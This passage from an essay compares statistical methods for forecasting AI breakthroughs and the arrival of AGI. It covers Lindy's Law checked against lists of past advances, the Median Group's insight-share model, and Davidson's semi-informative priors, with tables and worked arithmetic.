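| 2016 | Transformer | 14% | 2% |
| 2021 | Chatbots trained with human feedback | 20% | 4% |
| 2023 | Chain of thought | 50% | 5% |

Forecasts based on Lindy's Law put deep learning furthest away just before it arrived. In 1988, the median date for the next advance was 2009, which was nearly right. Each year without an advance moves that date two years later, so by 2009 it was 2051.

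The rule looks better in the later rows, but a rule that always gave high chances would also look good in years just before a breakthrough. A fairer check is to add up the rule's yearly chances and compare the total with the number of advances that arrived. I leave out years when an advance had just happened, since the formula would give a 100% chance of another within a year.

The chances add up to 3.3 advances from 1968 to 2009, when one arrived, and to 3.4 from 2011 to 2023, when three arrived. The constant-rate method instead predicted too few advances, with chances that add up to less than half an advance between 2010 and 2023.

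Which rule has the better record depends on whose list of breakthroughs one accepts. Lindy's Law did better on Alexander's list after 2010 because the advances on that list come closer together towards the present. On the revised list, adding up the yearly chances under Lindy's Law gives about ten advances up to 2024, but only four arrived. A constant rate gives about two from 1986 onwards, and three arrived.

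Alexander calls Lindy's Law a useful upper bound on the wait because he thinks growth in research will bring the next paradigm sooner. The record doesn't support that, since fewer advances arrived on both lists than the rule predicted.

### What share of the ideas do we have?

In 2018 the Median Group used its list of AI insights, which goes back to China's Han dynasty, to build a forecasting model. The group defines an insight as an advance in understanding that lets a system do more without additional resources such as compute. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model estimates how long the rest will take.

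The core of the calculation fits in one line:

years left = insights found × (1 − f) / f ÷ insights per year

where f is the share already found. Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers have found 140 insights in 70 years and will keep finding two a year.

| Share already found | Insights left | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 560 | 280 |
| 50% | 140 | 70 |
| 80% | 35 | 17.5 |
| 95% | About 7 | 3.7 |

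The forecast depends almost entirely on the guess about the share. As long as the rate of discovery is constant, the length of the list doesn't affect the result. If a historian counted 1,400 insights over the same 70 years, ten times as many would remain, but researchers would be finding them ten times as fast. The list is useful only for showing whether the rate has changed. If researchers now found four insights a year instead of two, every figure in the last column would halve.

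A user with no idea of the share might treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that more than t years remain is then 70/(70 + t), which is Gott's formula applied to the age of the whole field. The model therefore improves on Lindy's Law only if the user has evidence about the share.

Such evidence is hard to get, because nobody can count insights that haven't been discovered yet. Counting all insights equally can also mislead. If each new insight comes sooner than the last but adds only half as much, the list will show discovery speeding up even though progress is slowing. Because users choose the share themselves, events since 2018 can't show whether the model is right, only whether a particular user's guess was too high or too low.

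### Dating AGI directly

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the date of AGI directly, without considering breakthroughs. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and knew only how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not yet produced AGI. He asked what that person should believe about when AGI would arrive, before seeing any evidence of how close researchers were.

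He began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the basic model as a series of yearly trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace initially treated every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so after N failures in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2).

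By the end of 2020, AI had gone 64 years without AGI, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of no AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI. The result has the same form as Lindy's Law with an age of 65 years.

Davidson rejected this figure because Laplace's rule also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year. He replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance of 1/X. In the simplest version of his framework, the chance of no AGI in the next t years is

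(X + N − 1) / (X + N − 1 + t)

With X = 300, Davidson in effect adds 299 imaginary years of failure to the 64 real ones. The chance of no AGI by 2036 is then 363/379, so the chance of AGI by that year falls from 20% to about 4%.

The forecast then depends on X. Davidson considered how often serious scientific fields succeed in building ambitious but feasible technologies, and how often technologies transform work and society. He settled on first-year chances between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and stressed that the choice is subjective.

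He also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or in the compute used to develop the largest systems, instead of as a period of calendar time. Both were growing fast, so he expected unusually many trials in the years to 2036. The table gives his chances of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
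|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate gave 30% of the weight to each of these measures and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

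A reader of the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the approach useless, arguing that a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson had already argued that the trials need not be real events, because they are only a convenient way to spread probability over how much effort AGI might take. That answers the complaint about the trials, but choosing X is still difficult, and Davidson agreed that different people would reach different results.

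He also considered versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These versions lowered the chance of AGI in the field's early decades but hardly changed the figure for 2036, because he made no assumption about how many achievements researchers had completed by 2020. Assuming that two advances are still missing today has a much larger effect.

Davidson's 8% estimate can't be disproved before 2036, and even then it would be compatible with either outcome. With X = 300 and calendar years as trials, the chance for the following ten years would fall to 2.6% if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026. Khoja's forecast of a 50% chance by the end of 2028 uses a different definition of AGI, but most of the difference between the two comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately excluded, such as what current models can do.

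His framework is more useful against the argument that 70 years of failure make AGI very unlikely to arrive soon. To put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, a person would have had to believe in 1956, before the failures began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.
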